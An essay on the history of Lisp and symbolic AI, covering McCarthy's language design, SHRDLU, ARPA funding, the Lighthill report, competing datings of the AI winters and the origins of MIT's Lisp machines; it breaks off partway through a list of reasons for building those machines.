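# Lisp, symbolic AI and the AI winter: the history and its use in debates about hype cycles

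## Symbolic AI and the Lisp language

Lisp is a programming language that the computer scientist John McCarthy designed in 1958. For decades it was the main language of American research in artificial intelligence (AI). In the 1980s AI became a business. Some companies sold expert systems, which are programs that apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists to a narrow problem. Others sold Lisp machines, single-user computers with processors and system software designed to run Lisp efficiently. From 1987 the market for Lisp machines collapsed, and interest in AI and funding for it also fell sharply. Researchers call this kind of decline after a boom an AI winter.

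Critics of the present boom in language models, the neural networks that learn from large amounts of text, often cite the collapse of the late 1980s as a precedent. How good a precedent it is depends on what failed. It may have been a language, a type of computer, an approach to AI, a way of funding research, or mainly the expectations around all of these. The two questions are therefore what Lisp had to do with the winter and what the episode means for AI today.

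- **1956:** McCarthy and colleagues hold a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, the first organised study of AI.
- **1958:** McCarthy designs Lisp, and he and Marvin Minsky start an AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).
- **1962:** ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, opens the office that will pay for most American AI research.
- **1973:** British and American funders begin the cuts of the 1970s. Many writers call this period the first AI winter; some historians deny that it was a winter at all.
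- **1983:** The same agency, by now DARPA, starts Strategic Computing, a programme to build military applications of AI and faster computers.
- **1987:** The Lisp machine market collapses and the late-1980s winter begins.
- **1993:** Strategic Computing ends.

### Symbols, rules and the rival approach

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules and reasons by manipulating them. A programmer might store the fact that one block supports another as a list of three symbols, the name of the relation followed by the names of the two blocks. Rules specify what the program may conclude from such facts, or what it must do before it can move the lower block. Anyone who can read the notation can see which facts and rules the program uses.

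A neural network, by contrast, consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A training procedure uses examples to change these strengths little by little until the network's outputs improve, so nobody has to write rules or put the knowledge into words first. What the network learns is spread across many numbers, which makes it hard to inspect. People can check and correct every rule in a symbolic program, but they also have to write them all.

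Both approaches date from the 1950s. Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, the most important of the early neural networks, in a university laboratory with money from the US Navy. But symbolic AI came to dominate the field's institutions. Four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, were AI researchers: Minsky, McCarthy, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. The historian Thomas Haigh points out in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column in Communications of the ACM, that all four preferred the symbolic approach. Textbooks also favored it. Haigh's next column there, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, quotes Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook, which dismissed in two sentences learning programs that start from random networks, on the ground that "none of them have met with any degree of success". The "AI" that people bought or funded in the 1980s was therefore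 nearly always symbolic.

Newell and Simon, at Carnegie Mellon University, turned this preference into a scientific claim. Their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, defined a physical symbol system. Such a system contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which are structures of symbols in some physical relation, such as one next to another. It also contains processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression *designates* an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object, or can behave in ways that depend on the object. The system *interprets* an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. All general-purpose computers strongly resemble this description, and Newell and Simon thought a machine defined by a language like Lisp resembled it most closely.

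In their physical symbol system hypothesis, Newell and Simon proposed that physical symbol systems are both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. By "sufficient" they meant that any physical symbol system of enough size can be organised further to show general intelligence. By "necessary" they meant that anything with general intelligence, including human beings, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. By general intelligence they meant action of the same scope as human action, within some limits of speed and complexity.

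Newell and Simon offered the physical symbol system hypothesis as an empirical generalisation that could turn out false, and compared it to the germ theory of disease. As evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence, they cited twenty years of programs that handled puzzles, games, scheduling, language and vision. Chess programs had gone from playing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs in ten or fifteen years. As evidence that symbol systems are necessary, they cited psychology, where researchers recorded people thinking aloud while solving problems and then wrote programs that reproduced their steps. They also counted the lack of a worked-out rival theory in the hypothesis's favour, because they found the candidates, behaviourism and Gestalt psychology, too vague.

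Newell and Simon's evidence was weaker than their claim, because a long list of narrow programs supports a conclusion about general intelligence only if one assumes that the list will keep growing and that the programs can be combined. Their argument that the hypothesis had no rivals overlooked neural networks, whose later success mainly challenges the claim that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence. Language models have a broad competence that nobody wrote down as symbols and rules. A defender can answer that these models run on ordinary digital computers, or that analysis may yet find something like symbols inside them. The first answer concedes too much, since Newell and Simon insisted that they were making a claim about the architecture of intelligence and not just saying that a computer could produce it.

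The lecture also proposed a second hypothesis, that a symbol system solves problems by search. It generates candidate solutions, tests them, and modifies them until one passes. The number of candidates usually grows far too quickly for any computer to check them all, so the program needs heuristics, rules of thumb that are quick and sometimes wrong, to choose what to try next. Much early AI research consisted of looking for good heuristics.

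### How Lisp works

McCarthy wanted a language for a program he called the Advice Taker, which he proposed in November 1958. Users would give it facts as sentences in a formal language, and it would decide what to do by drawing logical conclusions from them. Programming languages of the time were mainly for arithmetic. Newell, Simon and the programmer Clifford Shaw had already built a language for handling lists, called IPL, at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. McCarthy recalled in *History of Lisp* (1979) that he was little tempted to copy it, because IPL's form was based on software that happened to exist for RAND's computer and he preferred to write programs as formulas, as in IBM's new language Fortran.

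The basic unit in Lisp is a pair, which is one word of computer memory split into two halves that each hold the location of something else. McCarthy (1960) described how to build lists from pairs in *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I*. The list (A B C) is a chain of three pairs. The first half of each pair points to an item, and the second half points to the next pair, except in the last pair, where it points to NIL, a special symbol that marks the end. The first half can also point to another list, so lists can be nested to any depth.

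Lisp programs handle lists mainly through three operations. *Car* returns the first half of a pair, and so the first item of a list; *cdr* returns the second half, and so the rest of the list; *cons* makes a new pair. The names *car* and *cdr* come from the layout of memory in the IBM 704, the machine on which McCarthy's group first ran the language. Lists built from pairs suit programs whose expressions grow to unpredictable sizes, because each new pair can be stored anywhere in memory.

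In early Lisp, the expression (PLUS 3 4) is both a list of three items and an instruction to add three and four. Every Lisp program has this form. A program can therefore use ordinary list operations to take apart, change or build another program, then run the result with the function *eval*.

McCarthy had written *eval* as theory, to show that Lisp could describe a universal computing machine more briefly and clearly than Alan Turing's formalism. A colleague, Steve Russell, noticed that the definition would serve as an interpreter and coded it by hand, which gave the group a usable language. Lisp's notorious parentheses are a by-product of this history. McCarthy had planned a more conventional notation resembling Fortran, but the project "receded into the indefinite future" while a new generation of programmers grew to like the lists. In 1979 he conjectured that Lisp had survived because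 its programs are lists, "which everyone, including me, has regarded as a disadvantage".

Lisp checked the types of values while a program ran. In many languages, the programmer declares what kind of value each variable will hold, such as a whole number or a piece of text, so the computer can prepare the fastest instructions for it in advance. Lisp did not require these declarations. The same variable could hold a symbol at one moment and a long list the next, and the program checked which it held when necessary. This made it easy to try out half-formed ideas, because a researcher could define a function, test it and rewrite it without leaving the system. It also slowed every step. Arithmetic in the early Lisps ran 10 to 100 times slower than in Fortran, and the makers of Lisp machines later sold hardware to reduce such delays.

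**Automatic memory recovery.** A program that keeps making new pairs eventually fills the memory, mostly with pairs it no longer needs. In IPL the programmer had to erase these explicitly. Lisp recovers their memory automatically, a process called garbage collection. The 1960 system began with about 15,000 free words of memory linked in one list, and each *cons* took the next word from the front. When the list ran out, the system followed every chain of pointers from a fixed set of starting places and marked each word it reached by making the word's sign negative. Words it could not reach were useless because no program could find them again. The system then swept through memory, returned all unmarked words to the free list and restored the signs of the rest. This took several seconds, so it was worth doing only if it recovered several thousand words.

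Garbage collection embarrassed its inventors at the first on-line demonstration of Lisp, given to visitors from industry. Partway through a calculation, the electric typewriter began to print "THE GARBAGE COLLECTOR HAS BEEN CALLED", followed by a page of statistics at ten characters a second. Nobody had told the audience about garbage collection, and the laughter and the typing used up the remaining time.

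### A worked example

McCarthy worked out much of Lisp's design in the summer of 1958 on a sample problem, the differentiation of algebraic expressions. In calculus, differentiation finds how fast a quantity changes, and it follows a few rules. The derivative of *x* is 1, and that of any other single symbol or number is 0. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. The derivative of a product of two factors is the derivative of the first times the second, plus the first times the derivative of the second, so the derivative of *x* times *x* is 2*x*.

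In a modern version of Lisp these rules, for sums and products of two terms, take six lines:

```
(defun d (e)
  (cond ((eq e 'x) 1)
        ((atom e) 0)
        ((eq (car e) 'plus) (list 'plus (d (cadr e)) (d (caddr e))))
        ((eq (car e) 'times) (list 'plus (list 'times (d (cadr e)) (caddr e))

(list 'times (cadr e) (d (caddr e)))))))
```

Here *e* is the expression to differentiate, *cadr* fetches the second item of a list and *caddr* the third. The word *cond* introduces a series of tests, which the computer tries in order until one succeeds. Suppose that *e* is the list (times x x). It is neither the symbol x nor any other single symbol, so the first two tests fail. Its first item is "times", not "plus", so the third test fails and the last rule applies. That rule builds a new list. The function calls itself on each factor, gets 1 as the derivative of x, and returns (plus (times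 1 x) (times x 1)). That is 1·*x* + *x*·1, or 2*x*, though simplifying it to 2*x* would take further rules of the same sort.

The first item of the list determines which differentiation rule applies. A complicated expression needs no extra code, because the function calls itself on the parts, however deeply they nest. The answer is another list, which the program can differentiate again or pass to a different program. The programmer does not have to specify how much memory the answer will need or when to discard intermediate results. Garbage collection began with this example, as McCarthy did not want to clutter an elegant definition with instructions for erasing data. He could not run his rule that summer because the list-processing version of Fortran that IBM's researchers had built did not let a function call itself, and they saw no need for it.

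Differentiation programs already existed, and McCarthy said that writing one was not his aim. He wanted to find out which operations symbolic computation needs. Like differentiation, logical deduction, algebra and the analysis of sentences involve examining the structure of an expression, choosing a rule and building a new expression.

### Which programs used Lisp

Because Lisp and AI grew up together it is easy to suppose that all the famous early programs ran in it. Several did not.

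| Program | Begun or published | What it did | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist | 1956 | Proved theorems in formal logic | IPL |
| General Problem Solver | 1957 | Solved puzzles by general methods | IPL |
| IBM's geometry program | late 1950s | Proved theorems in plane geometry | Fortran with list processing |
| STUDENT | 1964 | Solved algebra problems stated in English | Lisp |
| DENDRAL | 1965 | Worked out the structure of molecules | Lisp |
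| ELIZA | 1966 | Imitated a psychotherapist's conversation | MAD-SLIP, another list-processing system |
| SHRDLU | 1971 | Discussed and moved toy blocks | Lisp |
| MYCIN | 1972 | Diagnosed blood infections | Lisp |

The Logic Theorist, which many regard as the first successful AI program, is older than Lisp. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT, where Lisp was developed, but he used his own list-processing system. Programmers later rewrote both ELIZA and the General Problem Solver in Lisp, and students often encounter those versions, which helps explain why people think the originals were written in Lisp. The programs in the table all use list processing, and Lisp was the most successful way of doing it.

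By the 1970s, though, AI researchers were used to working in Lisp. The main AI laboratories used computers from the Digital Equipment Corporation, whose engineers had included some instructions with Lisp in mind. DENDRAL and MYCIN, which became the models for the expert systems of the 1980s, were both Lisp programs, and companies that wanted to copy them tended to adopt the language too. Convenience and custom linked Lisp to symbolic AI, and a researcher could give up either without the other, but buyers in the 1980s had less reason to distinguish between them.

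### SHRDLU and the blocks world

SHRDLU was the most admired Lisp program of its time, and students of AI read extracts from its conversations for decades. Terry Winograd wrote it for his doctoral thesis at MIT. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* describes a system that answers questions, carries out commands and accepts new information in ordinary English.

*A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) uses an example to explain why understanding language takes more than grammar. Two boys, Sam and Bill, hoped to invite some girls to the cinema, "but they didn't have any money". Readers know that "they" means Sam and Bill because the person who invites usually pays. No program could hold all the knowledge of this kind that a person has, so Winograd chose a subject small enough for a program to hold nearly all the relevant facts: a table, a box,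 some coloured blocks and pyramids, and a robot arm, all simulated on a screen.

SHRDLU had three main parts. One analysed the grammar of each sentence, another held procedures for the meanings of words and phrases, and a third made deductions and plans. The program stored facts about the scene as short lists, such as one recording that a particular block is red. According to *Winograd's SHRDLU*, the behaviour of the blocks was written in PLANNER, a language for deduction that ran on top of Lisp. The three parts worked together on each sentence. For instance, "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two readings, and SHRDLU discarded the one that made no sense in the current scene.

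The results were striking for 1971. When Winograd typed a request to pick up a big red block, the program first moved a green one off the top of it. When he told it to grasp "the pyramid" and there were three, it replied that it did not understand which one he meant. After he defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, the program built one. It could explain why it had moved an object by looking back through its record of goals. A reply took 10 to 15 seconds on average.

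Even the published conversation had gaps. Asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, SHRDLU answered that it did not know. No pyramid in the scene was supporting another, and the program could not examine its own procedures, which contained the answer. In the same chapter, Winograd warned that a program's output can deceive. He wrote that ELIZA and STUDENT had impressed people only because their designers had severely restricted the kind of understanding the programs attempted. He hoped that SHRDLU was different, since it dealt with its small subject in depth.

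According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue, and that SHRDLU was never robust enough to work reliably even on the subject of blocks. He left AI research and became a theorist of software design and of how people use computers. Michael Wooldridge, an AI researcher whom Haigh quotes, writes that colleagues had expected SHRDLU's techniques to lead to more general systems, but that this hope "was not realized".

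Engineers call this weakness brittleness, meaning that a system tends to fail badly just outside the cases it was built for. SHRDLU was possible because its small world kept the number of things to search through low and let Winograd write a separate routine for each verb. Applying the method to hospital records, for example, would have meant writing new routines by hand for every word and every fact. A generation of MIT students mainly produced microworlds like this one, and Haigh notes that few of the systems described in textbooks were ever used beyond carefully chosen demonstrations. A sponsor who saw only the demonstration could not easily tell whether the system could be developed any further.

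### How ARPA paid for AI in the 1960s

American AI research began with little funding. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the Dartmouth workshop. At MIT in 1958, Jerome Wiesner, who ran a laboratory with military funding, asked McCarthy and Minsky what they needed for an AI project. They asked for a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch (a machine for punching cards). He agreed, and asked them to supervise some of his six graduate students in return. McCarthy remembered that nobody ever wrote a proposal.

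IBM had supported the Dartmouth workshop and employed McCarthy for a summer, so industry might have become the main backer, but its interest cooled. An internal IBM report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI, according to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), a history of government funding.

Funding for AI grew sharply after ARPA opened its Information Processing Techniques Office in 1962. The office's first director, J.C.R. Licklider, who had taught at MIT, argued that AI was a key to advanced military command systems. Project MAC, an MIT programme on sharing one computer among many users, put about $770,000 of its $2.3 million annual budget into AI, with few specific objectives. Stanford, where McCarthy had moved, became another centre, and a larger grant in 1965 allowed it to start five major team projects. Carnegie Mellon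 began on a smaller scale but was receiving substantial ARPA money by the 1970s. Newell wrote in 1984 that support of this kind "had not been in our wildest imaginings".

ARPA's funding was unusual in its terms as well as its size. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that ARPA backed well-connected groups without formal competitive review and without requiring specific results. It reputedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of that money went to MIT and Stanford. Licklider left ARPA to run Project MAC, which ARPA funded, and then returned for a second term as director of the office.

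This looks improper by modern standards, but it is hard to call it a failure, because the same office, working in the same way, paid for early computer graphics, time-sharing and the work that led to the internet. AI funding was also small compared with the rest of the military's spending on computers. The number of graduate students at each centre grew quickly, and researchers could follow a problem wherever it led. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, later wrote that if AI was a servant of the military it had "a wildly indulgent master".

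AI was vulnerable because it depended on the goodwill of so few people. It needed expensive computers, its work took place in a handful of laboratories, and in its first decades it produced almost nothing that a company could sell. Haigh concludes that the field's health came to depend on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was close.

Simon forecast in 1960 that within "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically capable of replacing people in any function in an organisation. He expected that within ten years they would match the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information. He thought more people would then work as elephant drivers and wheelbarrow pushers, and fewer as scientists and executives. Neither forecast came true on time. Optimistic forecasts were common in computing at the time, and Haigh observes that those for graphics and databases eventually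 came true. AI forecasts went further beyond what the available methods could do. Simon's methods were the heuristic search and list processing of the Logic Theorist.

ARPA became less indulgent towards AI from 1969. Its managers gave the field a formal programme with its own budget line and began to ask for interim reports and tangible results. MIT's proposals reflect the change. The *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* opens with a variety of goals united by "the search for principles of intelligent behavior". Its successor, the *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, opens with a list of milestones, and its plans include more powerful problem-solving with SHRDLU.

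## Which period was the first AI winter?

Many writers call the years after ARPA began asking for tangible results the "first AI winter". The term "AI winter" became widely known through a 1984 panel discussion, whose speakers used it for a disaster that might lie ahead. Writers applied it to the 1970s only later, and whether it fits depends on how "winter" is defined.

### The panel of 1984

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's professional society, held its 1984 conference in Austin, Texas, during a commercial boom in AI. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel there about the unease of older researchers. Drew McDermott of Yale chaired the panel. The speakers were Mitch Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*; Roger Schank, also of Yale; Ron Ohlander of DARPA; B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University; and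 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built one of the first successful commercial expert systems.

Popular accounts often put Marvin Minsky on the panel, but the transcript does not support this. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper on how language researchers should talk to journalists, cites Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI and credits Schank and Minsky with describing a winter in the 1970s. In the transcript, nobody on the panel calls the 1970s a winter, and Minsky's name comes up only once, when Waldrop mentions that he and Minsky had been guests at a seminar run by the writer Isaac Asimov earlier that week. Another famous founder of AI, John McCarthy, did speak from the floor, offering help to anyone who wanted to organise a workshop.

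Drew McDermott asked the audience to imagine the worst case, five years ahead:

- Strategic Computing, DARPA's new programme, "collapses miserably as autonomous vehicles fail to roll".
- Japan's Fifth Generation computer project goes nowhere, and the Japanese government gets out of computing.
- Every start-up company fails.
- Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and the other large companies lose interest.
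- A backlash makes it impossible to get money for anything connected with AI.
- Researchers hurriedly rename their projects.

He said that some people called this condition the "AI Winter". The comparison with nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from a nuclear war would chill the planet, was a joke. Someone had asked him whether "nuclear winter" meant that the money for nuclear weapons had run out.

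No one on the panel described the chain reaction found in later retellings, which turned the joke into a theory that pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders, until serious research stops. Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and was worried about big business instead. Large companies, he said, were filling their AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject, and when these groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to the top of the Defense Department.

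Drew McDermott thought both the worst case and a milder version of it were unlikely. Ohlander expected a shakeout among the makers of machines and expert systems, but thought government funding would hold steady. Chandrasekaran foresaw an "AI dusk", a smaller and less fragile bubble. John McDermott doubted that disappointment would drive customers away, since people who found a program less capable than they had hoped would become better informed. An audience member objected that the companies with the most money to spend relied on hastily trained staff and had high expectations.

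### Five tests

The events on McDermott's list need not happen together. A government can cancel a programme while companies are still hiring, and researchers can lose their grants while the public reads more about AI than ever. An AI winter involves a fall in both funding and interest, so anyone who claims that one occurred has to specify whose funding and interest fell. Five measures are in common use, and each has a weakness.

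| Test | Sign of a winter | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Money for AI falls sharply | A steady total can hide the ruin of one laboratory or one country |
| Researchers | Fewer people work on AI | Students already in training keep arriving for years |
| Publications | Fewer papers and books appear | Writing lags behind research, and authors can rename their subject |
| Press attention | Journalists lose interest | Hostile articles count as attention too |
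| Companies | AI firms fail or leave the business | The test is useless before such firms exist |

The tests can give different results, as the mid-1960s show. Machine translation researchers had received military funding for a decade when, in 1966, ALPAC, a committee sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. American funding for the subject then dried up, after about $20 million of spending, and some researchers lost their careers.

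Judged by funding, this was a hard winter for machine translation. But ARPA had increased Stanford's allocation for AI only the year before, and in 1966 a new AI centre opened at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation separate from the university. *A brief history of AI* (2021) nevertheless treats the ALPAC report as one of two reports that began a general AI winter, with major cuts in the late 1960s and no recovery until the 1980s. That dating puts the start of the winter in the years when ARPA was most generous.

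### The Lighthill report and British AI

The other report has a much better claim. In September 1971 Brian Flowers, the head of Britain's Science Research Council, wrote to James Lighthill about reviewing AI. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids and aircraft noise, and he had no background in AI. He said in the *Lighthill Report* (1972) that he had agreed to describe how the field looked to a lay person after two months with the literature. He later said the work took 39 days, for which he charged £12.60 a day. The council published the report in 1973 together with replies from researchers.

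Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was automation for industry and other practical uses, and category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, the bridge between them, consisted mostly of attempts to build robots with some general intelligence. He found useful results in A and C, though he credited them largely to the established disciplines involved. He found very few in B, and without B nothing connected the other two, so he doubted "the whole concept of AI as an integrated field of research".

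Lighthill's main technical argument concerned combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of candidates that a search program has to check. He wrote that faster machines did little to help theorem-proving programs, because the explosion soon cancelled the gain. In a postscript, he praised SHRDLU, Winograd's program for discussing toy blocks, but added that "One swallow does not make a summer".

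McCarthy answered that AI researchers had recognised combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He also rejected the three categories, writing in a review quoted in *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) that taking them seriously would make AI researchers "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". For McCarthy, AI was the study of problem-solving itself, whether by people or machines, which Lighthill's scheme had no place for. McCarthy was right that the scheme assumed part of its conclusion, but recognising the explosion did not give researchers a way round it. During the 1970s, researchers applied the new mathematics of computational difficulty to AI and found that nearly all its central problems belonged to classes with no known method that stayed fast as the problems grew.

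Jon Agar, a historian of science, went through Lighthill's papers and gives two reasons for this verdict. Lighthill had held throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, and category B was the part of AI that had none to solve. Agar also found that the council had steered the supposedly independent inquiry before it began. Thomas Haigh goes further, writing in *Communications of the ACM* that the purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in Britain. There was also a financial motive, as Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main British centres, were both pressing the council for expensive American computers, according to *Brain boxes* (Bushell 2025), an account by the Royal Society's archivist.

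Lighthill's report is poor evidence of a spontaneous loss of confidence in AI, because the funding council's doubts came first and helped to produce it. The council's steer does not, however, make his criticisms wrong. Michie complained for years that Lighthill was unqualified and had been too hasty. Agar notes the irony that Michie himself had drawn the field in the 1960s as two solid areas joined by a bridge with a question mark on it. Agar argues that Lighthill must have taken his map from Michie's, directly or indirectly, because the two are so similar.

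The report hurt British AI badly. Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, and Edinburgh lost people as well as money. Some of the damage had begun before the report. Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had helped to run Michie's department, left for Bristol in 1970, and those who stayed quarrelled over administrative work and access to the computer. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had turned to the study of the mind, sided with Lighthill in print. He thought AI worthwhile mainly for what it could reveal about human thought, and he coined the term "cognitive science" for such work. He moved to Sussex in 1974.

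AI research continued at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex after the report, so claims that it ended the field in Britain are exaggerated. Lighthill insisted in 1982 that his report had helped Edinburgh to flourish by letting the university sideline Michie. The computer scientist Roger Needham had broadly endorsed the report in 1973 but was less comfortable with it by 1982. In October of that year, he and a colleague advised that Edinburgh needed a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities", which is hard to reconcile with Lighthill's claim. Britain did have a winter by the funding test, and it lasted roughly a decade.

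### What ARPA's new rules did

The American story begins with a law that sources date differently. Haigh writes that in 1973 Congress, worried by the military's influence over universities during the Vietnam War, prohibited ARPA from funding work not directly related to military needs. The National Research Council dates the rule to 1969 and calls it the Mansfield Amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield.

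The statutes settle the matter in favour of 1969. Section 203 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969), approved on 19 November of that year, barred the Defense Department from spending its research money on any project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". The rule applied to all defence research, not just AI, but only to money authorised by that act. Congress relaxed the rule in *Public Law 91-441* (1970), approved on 7 October 1970, which required only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation" and let the Secretary of Defense judge whether one existed. It also recommended more government support for basic science, with a larger share going through the civilian National Science Foundation.

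The strict wording therefore lasted less than eleven months, and almost any computing project could have met the weaker one, so the law alone is a poor explanation for cuts in 1974. Its influence came through the people who managed the money. The National Research Council describes how Lawrence Roberts, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1969, and his successors had to justify AI by its immediate use to the armed forces. Haigh's date of 1973 is close to when this practice became established and the agency added "Defense" to its name.

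Lighthill's report then drew attention in the United States. Eleven researchers from SRI, Stanford, MIT and the University of Southern California wrote to Flowers about it in May 1973, but the Defense Department took Lighthill's questions seriously enough to set up its own panel, the American Study Group. According to the National Research Council, the group included some of AI's leading figures and raised some of the same doubts.

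DARPA moved money out of robotics as a result, and SRI, which had committed itself heavily to robots, suffered most. Speech research was the next to lose funding. Roberts had promised $3 million a year for five years from 1971 to groups that would build a computer able to understand continuous speech, and he intended to follow this with a second five-year project. HARPY, a Carnegie Mellon system, came closest to the targets and may have exceeded them, but nobody had settled beforehand how to run the tests. Some of DARPA's managers judged the programme a failure, and the agency never funded the second stage.

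*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) gives the usual summary of these events: two extremely negative reports, followed by sharp falls in funding and a downturn in enthusiasm in both countries. That is fair for Britain, but in the United States, according to the National Research Council, DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much" as the agency became more demanding. Ohlander had similarly told the 1984 panel that he thought the speech programme had lost out to newer interests, but that "the bulk of the AI program stayed intact".

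Neither source is ideal. Ohlander admitted that he had not been at DARPA at the time and was repeating what colleagues had told him. The National Research Council relied mostly on published accounts and interviews, and gave no yearly budgets for the 1970s.

The best-known testimony on the other side comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist who was then a graduate student at Stanford. He told Crevier that researchers had promised DARPA too much and, feeling unable to promise less in the next proposal, promised more. People at the agency lost patience. Moravec recalled hearing that the agency meant to teach some researchers "a lesson" by reducing contracts worth $2 million a year almost to zero.

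Moravec's account is also second-hand, and it is better evidence of a threat than of actual budgets. It is still good evidence of the mood in the elite laboratories, and it fits what happened at SRI and to the speech groups. The two accounts are compatible if DARPA cut particular projects severely and spent most of the money elsewhere in AI, on terms the researchers disliked. A laboratory head who had lost a robot project would have called that a collapse, even though the agency's total spending might not have fallen sharply.

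### Haigh's case against a 1970s winter

Haigh objects that both sides of this argument concern only a few places. He accepts that DARPA's changes hurt the famous laboratories, and in a later interview with the podcast network TWiT he spoke of a funding "frost" there. But the people in those laboratories also gave the keynote lectures and wrote the memoirs, so their bad years came to be seen as the whole field's. He therefore looked for numbers that covered all of the field.

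One of the two he found is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report appeared in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, supposedly the depth of the winter, it had 3,500. Membership had grown by roughly 23 percent a year since the report, compared with about 19 percent a year in the four years before it. Computing in general was growing too, but the ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

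The other measure is the frequency of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in Google's collection of digitised English-language books. The phrase's growth stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, recovered by 1970 and continued steadily through 1980. By this measure, the low point came during what most histories treat as a golden age.

Nearly 1,000 people registered for the International Joint Conference on AI in 1977, and in 1979 the community was large and confident enough to found the AAAI. A later SIGART bulletin described American AI as a few highly visible centres, many smaller sites and a scattering of people in other fields who thought AI might be useful to them. Only the highly visible centres had ever received funding through informal agreements.

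Haigh's figures are better evidence of interest in AI than of its funding. Joining SIGART cost little and did not require a research post, so the new members may have included many students and programmers who were simply curious. Mentions in books rise with criticism as well as enthusiasm, and by the 1970s several authors had attacked AI's promises at length. Neither figure is good evidence about Britain. Haigh calls the exercise a first step, and suspects that student enrolments, conference attendance and numbers of papers would show the same steady growth. Until someone compiles those figures, there is almost no evidence that the field as a whole shrank in the 1970s, and at least two measurements support the view that it grew.

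### Dating the winter

The 1970s do not qualify as a winter for AI as a whole, because funding and interest did not fall together. Interest and the number of people involved rose. Funding fell hard in Britain and for some American projects, but apparently not by much across DARPA's main centres. The companies test does not apply, because AI had hardly any companies then. The first period that meets the definition therefore began in the late 1980s, and Haigh is right, for the field as a whole, to call it the real AI winter.

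A narrower definition gives other answers. Britain had a severe winter after 1973 if the term means the loss of public funding in one country. If it means the collapse of a single speciality, the first winter was in machine translation in 1966. The common numbering, with a first winter from about 1974 to 1980 and a second from 1987, treats the experience of Edinburgh and a few American laboratories as that of the whole field. "The 1970s cuts" is a more accurate name for the earlier episode because it leaves open how far the damage spread.

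The collapse of the Lisp machine market belongs to the later period on any of these definitions. The 1970s cuts affected laboratories where researchers wrote in Lisp, but no company yet sold machines built for the language. MIT's researchers built their first Lisp machines in the mid-1970s, in the middle of the supposed winter. The market's manufacturers, investors and corporate customers arrived with the boom that was making Drew McDermott's colleagues nervous in 1984.

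## Lisp machines and how they ran Lisp

In the 1970s, while DARPA was pressing its AI laboratories for tangible results, the laboratories' Lisp programs were outgrowing their computers. Most serious Lisp work ran on the PDP-10, a large Digital Equipment Corporation computer that many people used at once. MIT's programmers decided that rewriting their Lisp yet again would not help, and in 1974 they began building their own computer.

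### Why the PDP-10 was no longer enough

The PDP-10 used 18-bit memory addresses, so a program could reach at most 262,144 words. Two of the best-known Lisp programs were Macsyma, MIT's system for algebra and calculus, and LUNAR, which answered questions in English from a database. According to *LISP Machine Progress Report* (1977), an MIT memo, neither would fit entirely into this address space, and future programs might need five or ten times as much.

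Sharing the computer made this worse. A time-sharing system switches rapidly between users, and it works well when most of them are typing or thinking, because it can move their idle programs to disk and fetch them back later. Lisp programs were too large for this and their users interacted with them too often, so the PDP-10 spent much of its time moving pieces of programs between disk and memory.

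Checking types also added overhead. MIT's PDP-10 Lisp reserved each page of memory for one type of object and determined an object's type from its address, so a number usually had to be stored in memory and reached through a pointer. To multiply two numbers, a compiled program fetched both from memory, multiplied them, and then called a routine to find a place for the result.

Thomas Knight, one of the new machine's designers, set out the case for it in his master's thesis at MIT. Knight (1979), in *Implementation of a List Processing Machine*, gave three reasons for abandoning the PDP-10:

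- **Address space.** PDP-10 Lisp packed a pair into one 36-bit word, as two 18-bit pointers. This was fast and compact, but longer addresses would have doubled the size of every pair and forced drastic changes to the interpreter and compiler.
- **Computing power.** Knight wanted an editor that knew which functions called the one a programmer was changing, and that warned of conflicts. Such tools work constantly, whereas time-sharing assumes that most users do nothing most of the time.
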